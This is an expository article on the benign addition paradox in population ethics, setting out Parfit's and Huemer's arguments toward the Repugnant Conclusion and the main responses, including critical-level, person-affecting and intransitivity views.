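# The Benign Addition Paradox in Population Ethics

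## From mere addition to benign addition

The benign addition paradox is a problem in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. It starts from a small population of very happy people and makes two changes. In the first, each of them becomes slightly happier, and a great many other people come to exist with lives only just worth living. In the second, everyone ends up equally well off, at a level above the average after the first change. Each change looks like an improvement. Yet together they replace a small, flourishing population with a vast one whose members have lives barely worth living, and most people find it very hard to believe that this would be better.

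The benign addition paradox derives from the mere addition paradox, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit first published in 1982. The only difference is that, in the newer argument, the original people become better off.

### Welfare levels and the Repugnant Conclusion

Both arguments can use a number, called the welfare level, to represent how well a whole life goes for the person living it. A life above zero is worth living, and a life below zero is worse than nothing. Michael Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, sets zero at the state in which it makes no difference whether one carries on or ceases to exist. Gustaf Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, avoids the comparison with not existing by defining a neutral life as one that is exactly as good for the person as a component of life that makes it neither better nor worse. For a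 hedonist, an experience with no pleasure or pain would be such a component. A population's total welfare is the sum of everyone's levels, and its average welfare is that sum divided by the number of people.

The task is then to rank whole populations by how good they are. "Better" here means better "from the point of view of the universe", a phrase Huemer borrows from Henry Sidgwick, rather than better for a particular person. As Parfit (1984) notes in *Reasons and Persons*, an earthquake that kills thousands is bad in this sense even though nobody has acted wrongly. Huemer sets aside every value except welfare, so the populations he compares do not differ in justice, freedom or knowledge. Peter Geach and Judith Jarvis Thomson both denied that anything can be better in this unqualified way. Huemer assumes that they are mistaken, as people working on the subject commonly do.

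The simplest way to rank populations is by total welfare, with more being better. This ranking implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living is better. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) describes the lives in the larger population as painless but drab, containing only "muzak and potatoes". Together they can still contain the most happiness, just as a vast heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each might contain the most milk.

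Parfit uses the mere addition paradox to argue that giving up the total ranking does not solve the problem.

### Parfit's mere addition paradox

Parfit compares three outcomes. In A, a large population has a very high quality of life. A+ contains the same group, just as well off, and a second group of equal size whose lives are worth living but less good. He puts the two groups on either side of the Atlantic before anyone had crossed it, so that the case involves no injustice. In A, the Americas are empty. B has as many people as A+, all equally well off, at a level below that of A but above the average in A+. For example, A could be ten billion people with a quality of life of 100, A+ the same ten billion at 100 and another ten billion at 50, and B twenty billion at 80.

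Parfit calls the difference between A and A+ mere addition. A+ has extra people whose lives are worth living, who affect no one else, and whose existence involves no social injustice. Parfit thinks few people can honestly say it would have been better if these people had never lived, so A+ is not worse than A. B is better than A+, because the worse-off half gains more than the better-off half loses (30 each against 20, on the numbers above) and the inequality disappears. If B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B is not worse than A. But Parfit supposes that most people also believe B is worse than A, since it has twice as many people and every one of them is worse off than anyone in A. This contradicts the first two beliefs, so at least one of the three must be rejected.

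One objection is that the argument is misleading because adding the second group seems harmless at first but leaves the original group worse off by the time A+ becomes B. Parfit replies that the outcomes can be compared without supposing that one turns into another. If A+ was the actual state of the world in the ninth century and never became B, one can still ask whether A would have been better and, separately, whether a change to B would have been an improvement. Huemer likewise uses "adding" people to describe how one possible world differs from another.

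There are at least two ways to accept the paradox's reasoning and still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, one of which comes from Parfit. He notes that "not worse than" need not mean "at least as good as". For example, a novelist and a poet may be competing for a literary prize, with neither worse than the other. If a second poet is slightly better than the first, it does not follow that the second poet is better than the novelist, because poets and novelists can be compared only roughly. Likewise, A+ may be not worse than A without being as good as A. It then follows only that B is not worse than A, C is not worse than B, and so on down the alphabet. Since "not worse than" is not transitive, Z can still be worse than A. Stephen Grover, in *Mere addition and the best of all possible worlds*, adds that this response is unavailable to anyone who thinks that mere addition makes an outcome better,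 since "better than" is transitive.

The other response is that inequality makes A+ worse than A. Everyone in A is equally well off, while in A+ half the people are worse off than the rest through no fault of their own. In 1984 Parfit replied that inequality makes an outcome worse when some existing people are worse off than others, but not when it comes about by mere addition. He retracted this in *Acts and Outcomes* (1996), writing that he should not have let the badness of the inequality depend on how it arose. The appeal to inequality is therefore stronger than a reader of the 1984 book would suppose.

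### Benefiting the original people

Both ways of avoiding the paradox depend on the original people being just as well off in A+ as in A. If the existence of extra people is neither good nor bad in itself, mere addition gives us no reason to call A+ better than A, and we need only grant that it is not worse. But if the original people also gain, the larger population is clearly better in at least one respect, and it is natural to call it better overall. The argument needs this stronger relation because a series of populations, each better than the last, can lead all the way to Z.

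The inequality remains, and may even grow, but anyone who objects to the addition on that ground must now argue that the inequality matters more than the gain to the original people. In a 1986 footnote, Parfit asks which would have mattered more if the smaller population had existed instead: that the inequality would have been less bad, or that "everyone who did exist would have been worse off". He finds it hard to deny that the second matters more.

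Huemer gives two reasons for the change. He wants to get around Parfit's suggestion that A+ might be merely not worse than A, and to meet person-affecting objections, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. In benign addition, the original people gain, whatever one thinks about the added people.

Benefiting the original people does not logically guarantee that the addition makes the world better. In Parfit's prize example, a slight improvement in the poet does not settle the comparison with the novelist, and one could say the same of a slight benefit to the original people. The claim that such an addition makes the world better is therefore a premise that needs its own support.

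### Where the argument and its names come from

The idea predates all of its names and appears in *Reasons and Persons*, a few pages after the original paradox, in what Parfit calls the second version. Here A+ is the smaller population, consisting of two extremely well-off groups of ten billion people each. New A contains twenty billion people who are all better off than anyone in A+, plus extremely many groups in other solar systems whose lives are only modestly good. Parfit argues that New A is better than A+, and then moves through New B and New C to New Z by small redistributions. He does not say outright that the twenty billion people in New A are the same individuals as in A+.

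A third version spreads the people out over time. In one possible future, humanity flourishes for two thousand years and then dies out when the Sun grows hotter. In another, those two thousand years go even better, and people dig caves where later generations live for many thousands of years, with lives that are much worse but still worth living. Anyone who calls this second future worse must believe that a history without the cave-dwellers is better, even though everyone in it has a worse life than people in the second future's first two thousand years. Parfit calls that belief absurd.

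Two years later Parfit rebuilt the second version as the "Second Paradox", this time making the benefit to the original people explicit. A+ again has two groups. In Alpha, both rise to a level of 105, and very many new groups exist at 45. From Alpha to Beta, the best-off people drop slightly, to 104, while an equally large group at the bottom gains much more. In Gamma the best-off drop to 103 in a similar trade, and the steps continue until Omega, where the first round of levelling ends. A second round begins with Alpha 2, in which the best-off are at 95 and the new groups at 40. After a hundred rounds comes Omega 100, an enormous population of lives barely worth living. Every step was a change for the better, so Omega 100 must be better than A+. In 1996 Parfit wrote that the Second Paradox "does not involve mere addition", but he offered no term for what it involves instead.

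Huemer introduced the term "benign addition" in 2008 for a case that he used in place of mere addition. He marks the phrase as his own but cites Parfit's 1986 essay and a 2002 discussion by Torbjörn Tännsjö for the case itself. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had named Huemer's second premise in 1989. According to Spears and Budolfson in *Repugnant conclusions*, Ng combined that premise with mere addition to prove much the same result.

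"Dominance addition" has since become a common rival label. William MacAskill uses it in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, in a passage quoted in *What is your confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Grilo 2022). MacAskill starts with ten billion people in bliss. They become better off still while ten billion others with fairly good lives join them. Everyone's welfare then evens out at a higher average, and the process repeats until it reaches Z. The label had appeared by 2003, when *The very repugnant conclusion* (Arrhenius, Segerberg and Sliwinski 2003) listed a "Dominance Addition Condition" among five requirements that no ranking of populations can meet together.

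### Huemer's three populations

Where Parfit needs a long series of outcomes, Huemer needs three.

| Population | Who exists, and at what welfare level | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 101, and 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

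The original people are the million who exist in all three, and the added people are the 99 million who exist only in A+ and Z. The addition step is the move from A to A+, and the levelling step is the move from A+ to Z.

Huemer's derivation takes three lines and has three premises. The first is the Benign Addition Principle: population x is better than population y if x contains everyone in y, all of them better off, plus some further people with worthwhile lives. The second is non-anti-egalitarianism: of two populations with the same people, the one with higher total welfare, higher average welfare and more equality is better. The third is transitivity: if x is better than y, then x is also better than any population that y is better than.

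1. A+ is better than A, by the Benign Addition Principle. Each of the original people gains one unit, and the 99 million added people have lives at level 1, which is above zero.
2. Z is better than A+, by non-anti-egalitarianism. The same 100 million people exist in both, the total rises from 200 to 300 million, the average rises from 2 to 3, and Z is perfectly equal.
3. Z is better than A, by transitivity.

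The levelling step imposes much larger individual losses than any step in Parfit's version. Each of the original people falls from 101 to 3, a loss of 98 units, so that each of the added people can gain 2. The losses total 98 million and the gains 198 million. Each of Parfit's redistributions imposes at most a small loss on anyone, and the group that gains is as large as the group that loses and gains far more than the other loses. Huemer levels welfare in a single step, which shortens the proof and makes it rely more heavily on the second premise.

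Huemer regards the argument as a proof, not a paradox, and the Repugnant Conclusion as one of the few real theorems that ethics has so far produced. For those who cannot believe the conclusion, the argument remains a paradox in the ordinary sense, because each premise looks hard to give up.

### The general form

Nothing depends on the particular figures. Let the starting population have n people at level h. Raise each of them by some amount d, and add m people at a positive level l. Then level everyone at z, which lies above l and below h + d. The addition step goes through whatever the numbers are, so long as d and l are both above zero. For the levelling step, the total before is n(h + d) + ml and the total after is (n + m)z. Rearranging shows that levelling raises the total whenever

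m > n(h + d − z) / (z − l).

A+ and Z contain the same people, so a higher total means a higher average, and perfect equality at z satisfies the remaining condition. In Huemer's case the right-hand side is 1 million × (101 − 3) / (3 − 1), or 49 million. With exactly 49 million added people, the totals in A+ and Z would tie at 150 million. Huemer adds 99 million, well above that threshold.

The formula also shows why the argument applies to any starting population. The Repugnant Conclusion requires a larger population whose lives are barely worth living, so we can set z as close to zero as needed and l halfway between zero and z. The right-hand side may become enormous, but it stays finite, so some number of added people exceeds it. Doubling the happiness of the original million, from 100 to 200, raises the threshold only from 49 million to 99 million. For ten billion people starting at 100,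 with a benefit of one unit each, added lives at 0.01 and a final level of 0.02, the threshold is about 101 trillion people. If members of the starting population have different levels of happiness, h can be their average, since the calculation depends only on their total happiness.

This assumes that welfare behaves like ordinary numbers. As Michael St. Jules points out in a comment on Grilo's post, if some lives are so good that no quantity of lesser welfare adds up to them, lowering those lives to equalize welfare never raises the total, so the second premise does not apply.

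The argument also works when Z's total is only slightly higher than A's, rather than three times as high. If Z has 100 million people at 1.01, its total is 101 million against A's 100 million. In A+, the original people each gain 0.001 and another 99 million people are added at 0.005, for a total of about 100.5 million. A suitable A+ exists however small the larger population's lead, and Huemer takes this to suggest the stronger conclusion that the population with the greater total is always better. The three premises do not strictly imply this. On the total view, a population that includes any number of people in terrible suffering can be better than A if it also has enough lives barely worth living, and Grilo notes that this does not follow from the premises.

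## The addition step and the levelling step: support and objections

Most people who reject the argument reject the addition step. Huemer defends it with a broader claim, the Modal Pareto Principle: if every being who would exist in either of two worlds would rationally prefer the first out of self-interest, then the first is better. The original people would prefer A+ because their welfare would be 101 instead of 100. He argues that the added people would also prefer it because they would rather live at level 1 than not live at all.

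Philosophers disagree about whether existing can be better for a person than never existing, but Huemer thinks the addition step holds either way. Everyone agrees that we should count the million people who exist in both worlds, and they gain. If we count the other 99 million too, they also gain.

This works against someone who is only unsure whose interests to count, but not against someone who thinks that extra lives can make the world worse without being bad for anybody. On that view, benign addition combines something good with something bad, and the good may not outweigh the bad.

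Inequality is one feature that might make A+ worse than A. Parfit's 1986 defence against this objection was partly that adding vast numbers of people at the bottom of his starting population, which was already split in half, left the better-off as a tiny fraction of the whole. He thought this was a less bad pattern. That defence isn't available here, because A is perfectly equal and all the inequality in A+ is new.

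His other reply does apply here. If it would have been better had the worst-off group never existed, it would have been better still had the next worst-off group never existed either, and so on up. By the same reasoning, it might turn out best if only the Norwegians had children in future.

In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit had come to accept that additions of this kind make things better. In one of his examples, the original people rise from 100 to 200 while a million times as many others exist at level 1, and he thinks the gain outweighs the inequality. The original people gain only one unit in A+, but objecting that this benefit is too small doesn't defeat the argument, because A+ could include the larger gain. With the original million at 200, the total in A+ would be 299 million, still below Z's 300 million, so the levelling step would work as before.

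Some arguments for the addition step don't rely on Modal Pareto. In *Transfinitely Transitive Value*, Kowalczyk (2021) extends transitivity to infinite sequences and uses this to argue that adding good lives makes the world better.

### Average and critical-level views

If we rank populations by average welfare alone, A+ is much worse than A, because the average falls from 100 to 2. Levelling raises it only to 3. The ranking is A, then Z, then A+, so on this view the argument fails at its first step.

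The average view implies what Arrhenius called the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people whose lives are worse than nothing can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. Sakamoto (2024) gives a small example in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*. In a population of ten people at level 10, adding a hundred people at level 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9. The average view therefore favours adding the one person whose life is worse than nothing.

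Variable-value views try to combine the advantages of the total and average views by tracking total welfare in small populations and average welfare in large ones. Huemer points out that the versions described by Yew-Kwang Ng and Thomas Hurka still imply the Sadistic Conclusion. They also make the value of having a child today depend on how many ancient Egyptians lived and how happy they were, which seems absurd.

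The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount c from each person's welfare before adding up the results. A life with welfare between zero and c is worth living for the person who has it, but adding it makes the world worse. In millions, A is then worth 100 − c, A+ is worth 200 − 100c, and Z is worth 300 − 100c. So A+ is better than A only if c is below about 1.01, and Z is better than A only if c is below about 2.02.

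| Critical level | A (millions) | A+ (millions) | Z (millions) | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | Z, A+, A |
| 1.5 | 98.5 | 50 | 150 | Z, A, A+ |
| 5 | 95 | −300 | −200 | A, Z, A+ |

The middle row shows that a view can reject a premise of the argument and still reach its conclusion. At a critical level of 1.5, the addition step fails, but Z is still best. The added people count against A+ because they are at level 1, but they count in favour of Z, where they are at level 3.

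Setting c just above 2.02 is not enough either. If c is 2.5, Z ranks below A, but 200 million people at level 3 would rank above A. To keep every population at level 3 below A, however large, c must be at least 3.

Raising c creates another problem. At a critical level of 5, the 99 million added people, existing on their own at level 1, would be worth −396 million. A million people in torment at −100 would be worth −105 million, so the tormented population would be better. Huemer finds this much less plausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit thinks "sadistic" is an unfair name for this conclusion, since people who hold the view would regret the suffering, but he says he can't see how the view could be true.

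He also considers a milder version, on which lives between zero and c neither add nor subtract value. It then wouldn't matter whether people in that range had fairly good lives or lives barely worth living. He calls this implication the Callous Conclusion.

Sakamoto proves that any ranking that meets some standard conditions and avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions must violate even a very weak relative of benign addition. This weak principle is that, for any population with positive welfare, some large enough improvement in their lives would make up for adding one person at level zero. The standard conditions are that equality is no worse than inequality with the same total, that raising everyone in an equal population is an improvement, and that the ranking is continuous, which roughly means that it has no sudden jumps as welfare levels change.

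The proof is a short version of the benign addition argument. If adding good lives is never worse than adding bad ones, continuity implies that adding one person at zero is exactly as good as adding a million people at zero. We can therefore improve the original population enough to make up for adding one person at zero, and then add any number of others at zero without further loss. Levelling then leaves everyone as close to zero as we like, and no step has made things worse.

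Sakamoto also constructs a ranking that escapes by dropping the weak principle. One part of its formula multiplies people's welfare levels together, so a single person at zero makes that part zero. A galaxy of trillions of happy people can therefore lose much of its value because it includes one person with a neutral life. Sakamoto regards this as unacceptable, which seems right.

### When neither population is better

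Another way to resist the addition step is to say that neither A+ nor A is better than the other, but that they aren't exactly equal either, like the novelist and the poet in Parfit's prize example. Philosophers call this relation parity, or imprecise equality.

Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, examines a precise version, critical-band utilitarianism, which replaces the single critical level with a range. One population is at least as good as another only if its adjusted total is at least as high for *every* critical level in the range. If the range is 0 to 5, A+'s adjusted total is 100 million higher than A's at level 0 but 395 million lower at level 5, so neither population is better. The same is true of Z and A. Z's adjusted total is still higher than A+'s at every level, so the levelling step holds.

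But now the benefit to the original people has almost no effect. At a critical level of 5, each added person counts as −4, and there are 99 of them for every original person. Each original person would have to gain more than 396 units, rather than 1, for A+ to count as better. With twice as many added people, each would have to gain more than 792. Enough added people can outweigh any benefit to the original people, however large.

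In the same way, losses to the original people need not make the outcome worse. Suppose the original million fell from 100 to 1 while 99 million others came to exist at level 4. At a critical level of 0, the total would rise from 100 million to 397 million, so on this view the result would not be worse than A.

Defenders can answer that 396 is the right figure. If the original people rose to 496, the average in A+ would be 5.95, and any levelling that raised the total would leave everyone above 5.95, which is outside the range. The argument would still go through, but it would lead only to lives good enough that a defender of the range has no objection to preferring a great many of them. For lives inside the range, the argument can be stopped only if the benefit is swallowed.

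I think this shows that the view is coherent, but it doesn't explain why adding people should produce parity. Nebel takes up John Broome's complaint about this. In the usual examples of parity, different values conflict. Sartre's student, for instance, must choose between fighting in a war and caring for his mother, and there may be no exact way to weigh patriotism against love. Adding good lives doesn't seem to involve such a conflict, because it's hard to say in what respect the added lives make things worse.

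Wlodek Rabinowicz replies by placing the range within each person's life. Most lives contain both good and bad things, and there may be no exact amount of happiness that makes up for a given amount of suffering. Some lives might therefore be on a par with never existing, and adding them would leave the world neither better nor worse. But on this view, lives in the range aren't worth living, so the Benign Addition Principle doesn't apply to them. Nebel also imagines a lizard that enjoys two minutes of mild pleasure and nothing else. Its life contains nothing bad to weigh against the good, so it seems barely worth living rather than on a par with never existing. Enough happy lizards would then be better than any number of excellent human lives.

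Parfit once suggested that a difference in numbers alone makes two populations only roughly comparable. Nebel tests this with bad lives. One person at −1 is clearly better than two people at −1. But if every extra person created a margin of imprecision, a small badness should fall within it as easily as a small goodness, and these two populations would be only roughly comparable. Parfit gave up the suggestion. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius recalls that he too had criticised it, and that Parfit switched at the last minute to a kind of imprecision that can also arise between populations of the same size. That moved Parfit's objection from the addition step to the levelling step.

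### Rejecting the levelling step

Z has a higher total and a higher average than A+, and Huemer argues that both should count in its favour. If they do, Z could fail to be better than A+ only if its greater equality made it worse, which almost nobody believes.

Some people refuse to trade a few large losses for many small gains, so they might still object to the size of the original people's losses. But Arrhenius shows that the argument doesn't need such trades. He uses a condition called Non-Elitism. According to Non-Elitism, it is an improvement if one of the best-off people loses slightly and enough of the worst-off rise to that person's new level, each gaining at least as much as that person lost. Repeated trades of this kind lead to the same result as the levelling step, though they may require many more than 99 million added people.

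Parfit wanted an objection to these trades that didn't rely on Elitism, his name for the view that favours the best-off people as such, which he thought morally monstrous. In 1986 he proposed Perfectionism, which concerns the best things in life, such as the best art and the best relationships. These disappear as the levelling continues. Suppose the world loses Mozart's music in the first small levelling, Haydn's in the next, and Venice later. Perfectionists say that losing one of the best things makes the change a change for the worse, even if it greatly benefits people overall.

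They have to say so early on, because near the bottom the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, and nobody would refuse to help the worst-off to preserve that. Losing Mozart also need not be a large loss for any individual, since people who miss a few performances of Mozart may get many extra performances of Haydn and be only slightly worse off.

Parfit was uncomfortable with Perfectionism, which he wrote seemed to him, "at times, crazy". There is a fairly smooth series of composers from Mozart down to muzak, and it is hard to see why no quantity of the nearly best could make up for losing the best. Huemer similarly argues that Mozart is only slightly better than Haydn, and hearing Mozart makes a person only slightly better off, so it is unclear where an unbridgeable gap could come from. He adds that a perfectionist might have to put Mozart for a few people ahead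 of food, shelter and medical care for millions.

Parfit's 2016 paper replaces the gap with imprecision. When the fall is steep, from level 200 to level 2, he says that levelling makes the world worse, because no art, science, deep love or friendship would be left. When the best-off fall only from 101 to 99 and vastly more people rise from 95 to 99, he says that the two populations are imprecisely equally good. A long series of such steps can then end with a worse population than it began with. He admits that the second claim isn't plausible in itself, but argues that the Repugnant Conclusion is even less plausible, and that an argument fails if its conclusion is harder to believe than the denial of one of its premises.

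This is a fair standard, but it is not clear that two values conflict here. As Arrhenius points out, the best things in life may *improve* for the people who rise from 95 to 99, and there are far more of them. He also asks what happens if nobody loses any of the best things. Suppose everyone in Z has sixty splendid years, followed by twenty years of suffering so horrible that the life as a whole is barely worth living. Perfectionism gives us no reason to resist levelling down to this version of Z, so it would be better than A. A drab Z of the same size, with no suffering and everyone slightly better off overall, is surely better still, and so better than A. Parfit mentions lives that combine splendid years with terrible suffering, but sets them aside.

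Nebel would change how we add up welfare instead. If the dimensions of wellbeing are incommensurable, meaning that no single scale measures them all, then perhaps no number of lives barely worth living contains a greater *sum* of wellbeing than a population of excellent lives. More total welfare is still always better, and the addition step stands. But Z no longer has a higher total than A+, so non-anti-egalitarianism doesn't apply. This is neater than Perfectionism because it doesn't add a value on top of welfare. Nebel still has to explain how a series of small declines can lead from excellent lives to drab ones, and appeals to parity there too.

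### Accepting the conclusion

The remaining option is to accept the conclusion. William MacAskill does, partly because he finds the premises close to indisputable. Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, objects that the premises' plausibility is what makes the argument a paradox, so it can't be a reason to accept the conclusion. That seems too quick, because strong premises are some reason to believe what follows from them. But Huemer would agree that they may not be enough. He says that the case for giving up an intuition is shaky when it merely conflicts with other strong beliefs. We should also want to know why the intuition might be mistaken.

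He offers four explanations. When we compare A and Z, we may be asking ourselves which world we would rather live in, which ignores how many other people get to live. We are also bad at grasping large numbers, so a billion years of pleasure hardly sounds better than a million. Third, we underestimate what small quantities add up to. If you fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it ends up about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. Finally, we find it hard to picture a life that is only just good, and may imagine one that is slightly bad instead.

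Parfit replies that we don't have to picture a large number to understand the claim that *no* number would be enough. His 1986 essay also describes a choice involving only one person, who can have either a hundred years of ecstasy or an endless life of muzak and potatoes, with each day barely worth living. Parfit would take the hundred years. It is proper here to ask which life you would prefer, so Huemer's first explanation doesn't identify a mistake in this case.

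Our difficulty in grasping large numbers might still be affecting our judgment. Huemer tests for this by shortening the ecstasy to one second, which we can grasp, and comparing it with a thousand years of mild pleasure. The mild pleasure now seems better. I find this less decisive than he does, because most of what Parfit counts among the best things in life can't happen in one second.

Huemer's explanations weaken the case against Z, but the fourth also weakens part of the case for it. If we can't reliably tell a life at level 1 from a life at level −1, we should be less sure of our intuitions about adding 99 million people at level 1.

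In *Confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion*, Grilo (2022) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how likely each premise was to be true, and fourteen answered. Their mean credence was lowest for dominance addition (71.6%), followed by non-anti-egalitarianism (76.6%) and transitivity (87%), and the answers for each premise ranged from 0 to 100%. With so few respondents, all volunteers from one forum, this ordering could easily be due to chance. Only six gave a probability for the Repugnant Conclusion itself, because Grilo added that question late, and their mean was 37.5%.

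## Person-affecting views: a cycle or the Repugnant Conclusion

Transitivity, which may look like the safest of the three premises, conflicts with a popular way of thinking about future people. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If he is right, the 99 million added people can't make A+ better merely by existing. The addition step still holds because the original people gain too.

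### How the narrow view leads to a cycle

On a narrow person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, and existing is not better for a person than never existing. A defender of this view can deny that mere addition makes an outcome better, since it is better for nobody.

With benign addition, A+ is better for a million people and worse for nobody. The narrow view's two claims don't prove that A+ is better overall, since they only state a condition that any better outcome must meet. But anyone who accepts that A+ is better for some people and worse for nobody, and still denies that it is better overall, needs another objection, such as inequality. That inequality would have to count against A+ without being bad for anyone, which the narrow view was supposed to rule out.

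To rank the other pairs, we can add up the gains and losses of the people who exist in both populations. Everyone in A+ also exists in Z, and the added people's gains from levelling (198 million) exceed the original people's losses (98 million), so Z is better than A+. Only the original people exist in both A and Z, and each of them loses 97 units by falling from 100 to 3, so A is better than Z. This gives a cycle in which A+ is better than A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z. The added people's welfare counts in Z's favour against A+ but not against A.

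A defender could avoid the cycle by refusing to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses, which would leave A+ and Z unranked. But then almost every policy that helps some people and harms others would also be unranked.

Parfit (2017) shows in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* that a cycle like this needs only three people. The table lists how long each person lives.

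| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 80 | Never exists |
| Q | 80 | Never exists | 60 |
| R | Never exists | 60 | 80 |

Q is better than P for Tom, R is better than Q for Harry, and P is better than R for Dick. In each comparison, nobody who exists in both outcomes is worse off, so the narrow view implies that each outcome is worse than one of the others. Parfit thinks the three outcomes are obviously equally good, since each contains one person who lives to 60 and one who lives to 80.

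Giving up transitivity wouldn't remove all of the view's problems, because some of its individual comparisons are hard to believe. In another of Parfit's cases, Mary would live to 70 and Kate to 50. Suppose that Kate lived to 60 instead, and that Ruth existed in Mary's place and lived to 25. That would be better for Kate and worse for nobody. Now suppose that Ruth lived to 30, and that Jill existed in Kate's place and lived to 10. That would be better for Ruth and worse for nobody. The narrow view implies that both changes are improvements, although together they reduce the total years lived from 120 to 40.

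### Lives of agony

Huemer objects to Narveson's view with a case that resembles benign addition, except that the new lives are terrible. Everyone who now exists becomes slightly better off, and ten billion new people come to exist in constant agony. If never existing wouldn't have been better for them, the change is worse for nobody and better for those who already exist, so on Narveson's view it is an improvement. Similarly, if the 99 million people added in A+ had a welfare level of −100 instead of 1, the narrow view would still rank the result above A.

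The usual fix is to say that existing can be bad for a person but can't be good for them. This gives the right answer about the agony, but it doesn't remove the cycle. The added people have worthwhile lives in both A+ and Z, so all the numbers in the cycle stay the same.

Parfit also argues that the repair is unprincipled. If nothing can harm or benefit us unless some alternative would have been better or worse for us, which is fairly plausible, then someone whose whole life is suffering isn't harmed by being caused to exist. If we think they *are* harmed, because suffering is bad in itself, we should also accept that a happy life can benefit the person who lives it. Parfit allows that our reasons not to harm people may be stronger than our reasons to benefit them, but he thinks the difference could only be one of degree.

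### Counting existence as a benefit

On a wide person-affecting view, being brought into a worthwhile life counts as a benefit. Parfit follows Jeff McMahan in calling this an existential benefit, and thinks someone can receive it even though never existing wouldn't have been bad for them. He compares this with killing, which harms someone if the rest of their life would have been good, even though being dead isn't a way of being badly off.

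The wide view removes the cycle but leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. In Z, the added people receive 3 units each, or 297 million in total, which outweighs the original people's loss of 97 million. Z is therefore better than both A and A+. If we count existential benefits in full, we get the same ranking as the total view.

We could compromise by counting existence as a benefit but giving it less weight than a gain to someone who would exist anyway. Parfit calls this a Two-Tier View. Suppose the benefit of existing counts at a fraction f of its full value. A+ still beats A, and Z still beats A+ because the same people exist in both. Z beats A only if 297f is greater than 97, so f must be above about 0.33. If f is lower, A beats Z and the cycle returns.

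| Weight on existence (f) | Z's advantage over A, with 99 million added people | Result | Added people needed for Z to beat A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −97 million | Cycle | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | −67.3 million | Cycle | About 323 million |
| 0.5 | 51.5 million | Z is best | About 65 million |
| 1 | 200 million | Z is best | About 32 million |

Any weight above zero leads to the Repugnant Conclusion if we add enough people. At a weight of 0.01, about 3.2 billion people at welfare level 3 are enough. If everyone in Z has a welfare level closer to zero, the number required is larger but still finite.

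A weight above 0.33 still allows cycles in other cases. Suppose f is 0.5 and we add 60 million people rather than 99 million. Putting everyone at 3 raises the total from 161 million to 183 million, so Z is better than A+. But the added people's existence now counts for only 90 million, which is less than the original people's loss of 97 million, so A is better than Z. The case of Tom, Dick and Harry produces a cycle at any discount, because in comparing P and Q, Tom's twenty extra years count in full while the twenty-year difference between Dick's life and Harry's is discounted. Discounting therefore leads to cycles in some cases and the Repugnant Conclusion in others.

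### Parfit's Wide Dual Principle

Parfit's 2017 paper also suggests a way to count existential benefits in full without preferring Z. According to his Wide Dual Principle, an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. In his example, a million people could exist at level 1,000, or a hundred billion people at level 1. The larger population receives about a hundred times as much benefit in total, but each person receives only about a thousandth as much. Parfit thinks the smaller population is better because the benefit to each person matters more here. Similarly, we could say that Z's threefold advantage in total welfare doesn't make up for its lives being only about 3% as good as those in A.

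This might be a plausible way to compare A with Z, but the paradox also involves A+. Parfit applies the principle to populations in which everyone is equally well off, and defers the question of inequality. It isn't clear what "benefiting each person more" would mean in A+, where all the original people are better off than in A but the average is far lower.

If it means a higher average, A+ does much worse than A in this respect, and we have a reason to reject the addition step. But Huemer shows that giving the average any weight leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose we start with a thousand people at level 100. We could add one person at −1, which leaves the average at about 99.9, or a million people at one millionth of a unit each, which lowers it to about 0.1. The two totals differ by only 2 units, out of about 100,000. We can make the difference in totals as small as we like relative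 to the difference in averages, so however little weight we give the average, in some such case it will favour adding the unhappy person over the million happy ones.

If we instead compare the outcomes person by person, A+ is better than A for all the original people, and the added people benefit too, so the addition step looks as strong as ever. To rank Z below A, a defender of the principle has to reject the levelling step or accept a cycle.

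Parfit admits that the Wide Dual Principle isn't enough by itself, because its concern for total benefits might be a premise in "more complicated and forceful arguments" for the Repugnant Conclusion. To resist them, he adds the belief that no increase in total benefits can outweigh great losses in the quality of people's lives if the benefits go to people whose lives are much worse. This belief is close to his 2016 objection to steep levelling, so the principle doesn't provide a separate way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

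### Temkin's case against transitivity

We could also accept the cycle. In *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (Temkin 1987), Larry Temkin argued that Parfit's paradox gives us reason to doubt that "better than" is transitive. He explains the paradox's three conflicting beliefs by saying that whether inequality counts against A+ depends on the alternative. It counts when the alternative is the levelled population B, where the worse-off people would have been better off, but not when the alternative is A, where they would never have existed.

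In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) contrasts two views of value. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. We could in principle give each outcome a score, and "better than" would be transitive because "higher than" is transitive for numbers. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter in judging an outcome can depend on which alternative it is compared with. So even if A is better than B and B is better than C, A may not be better than C.

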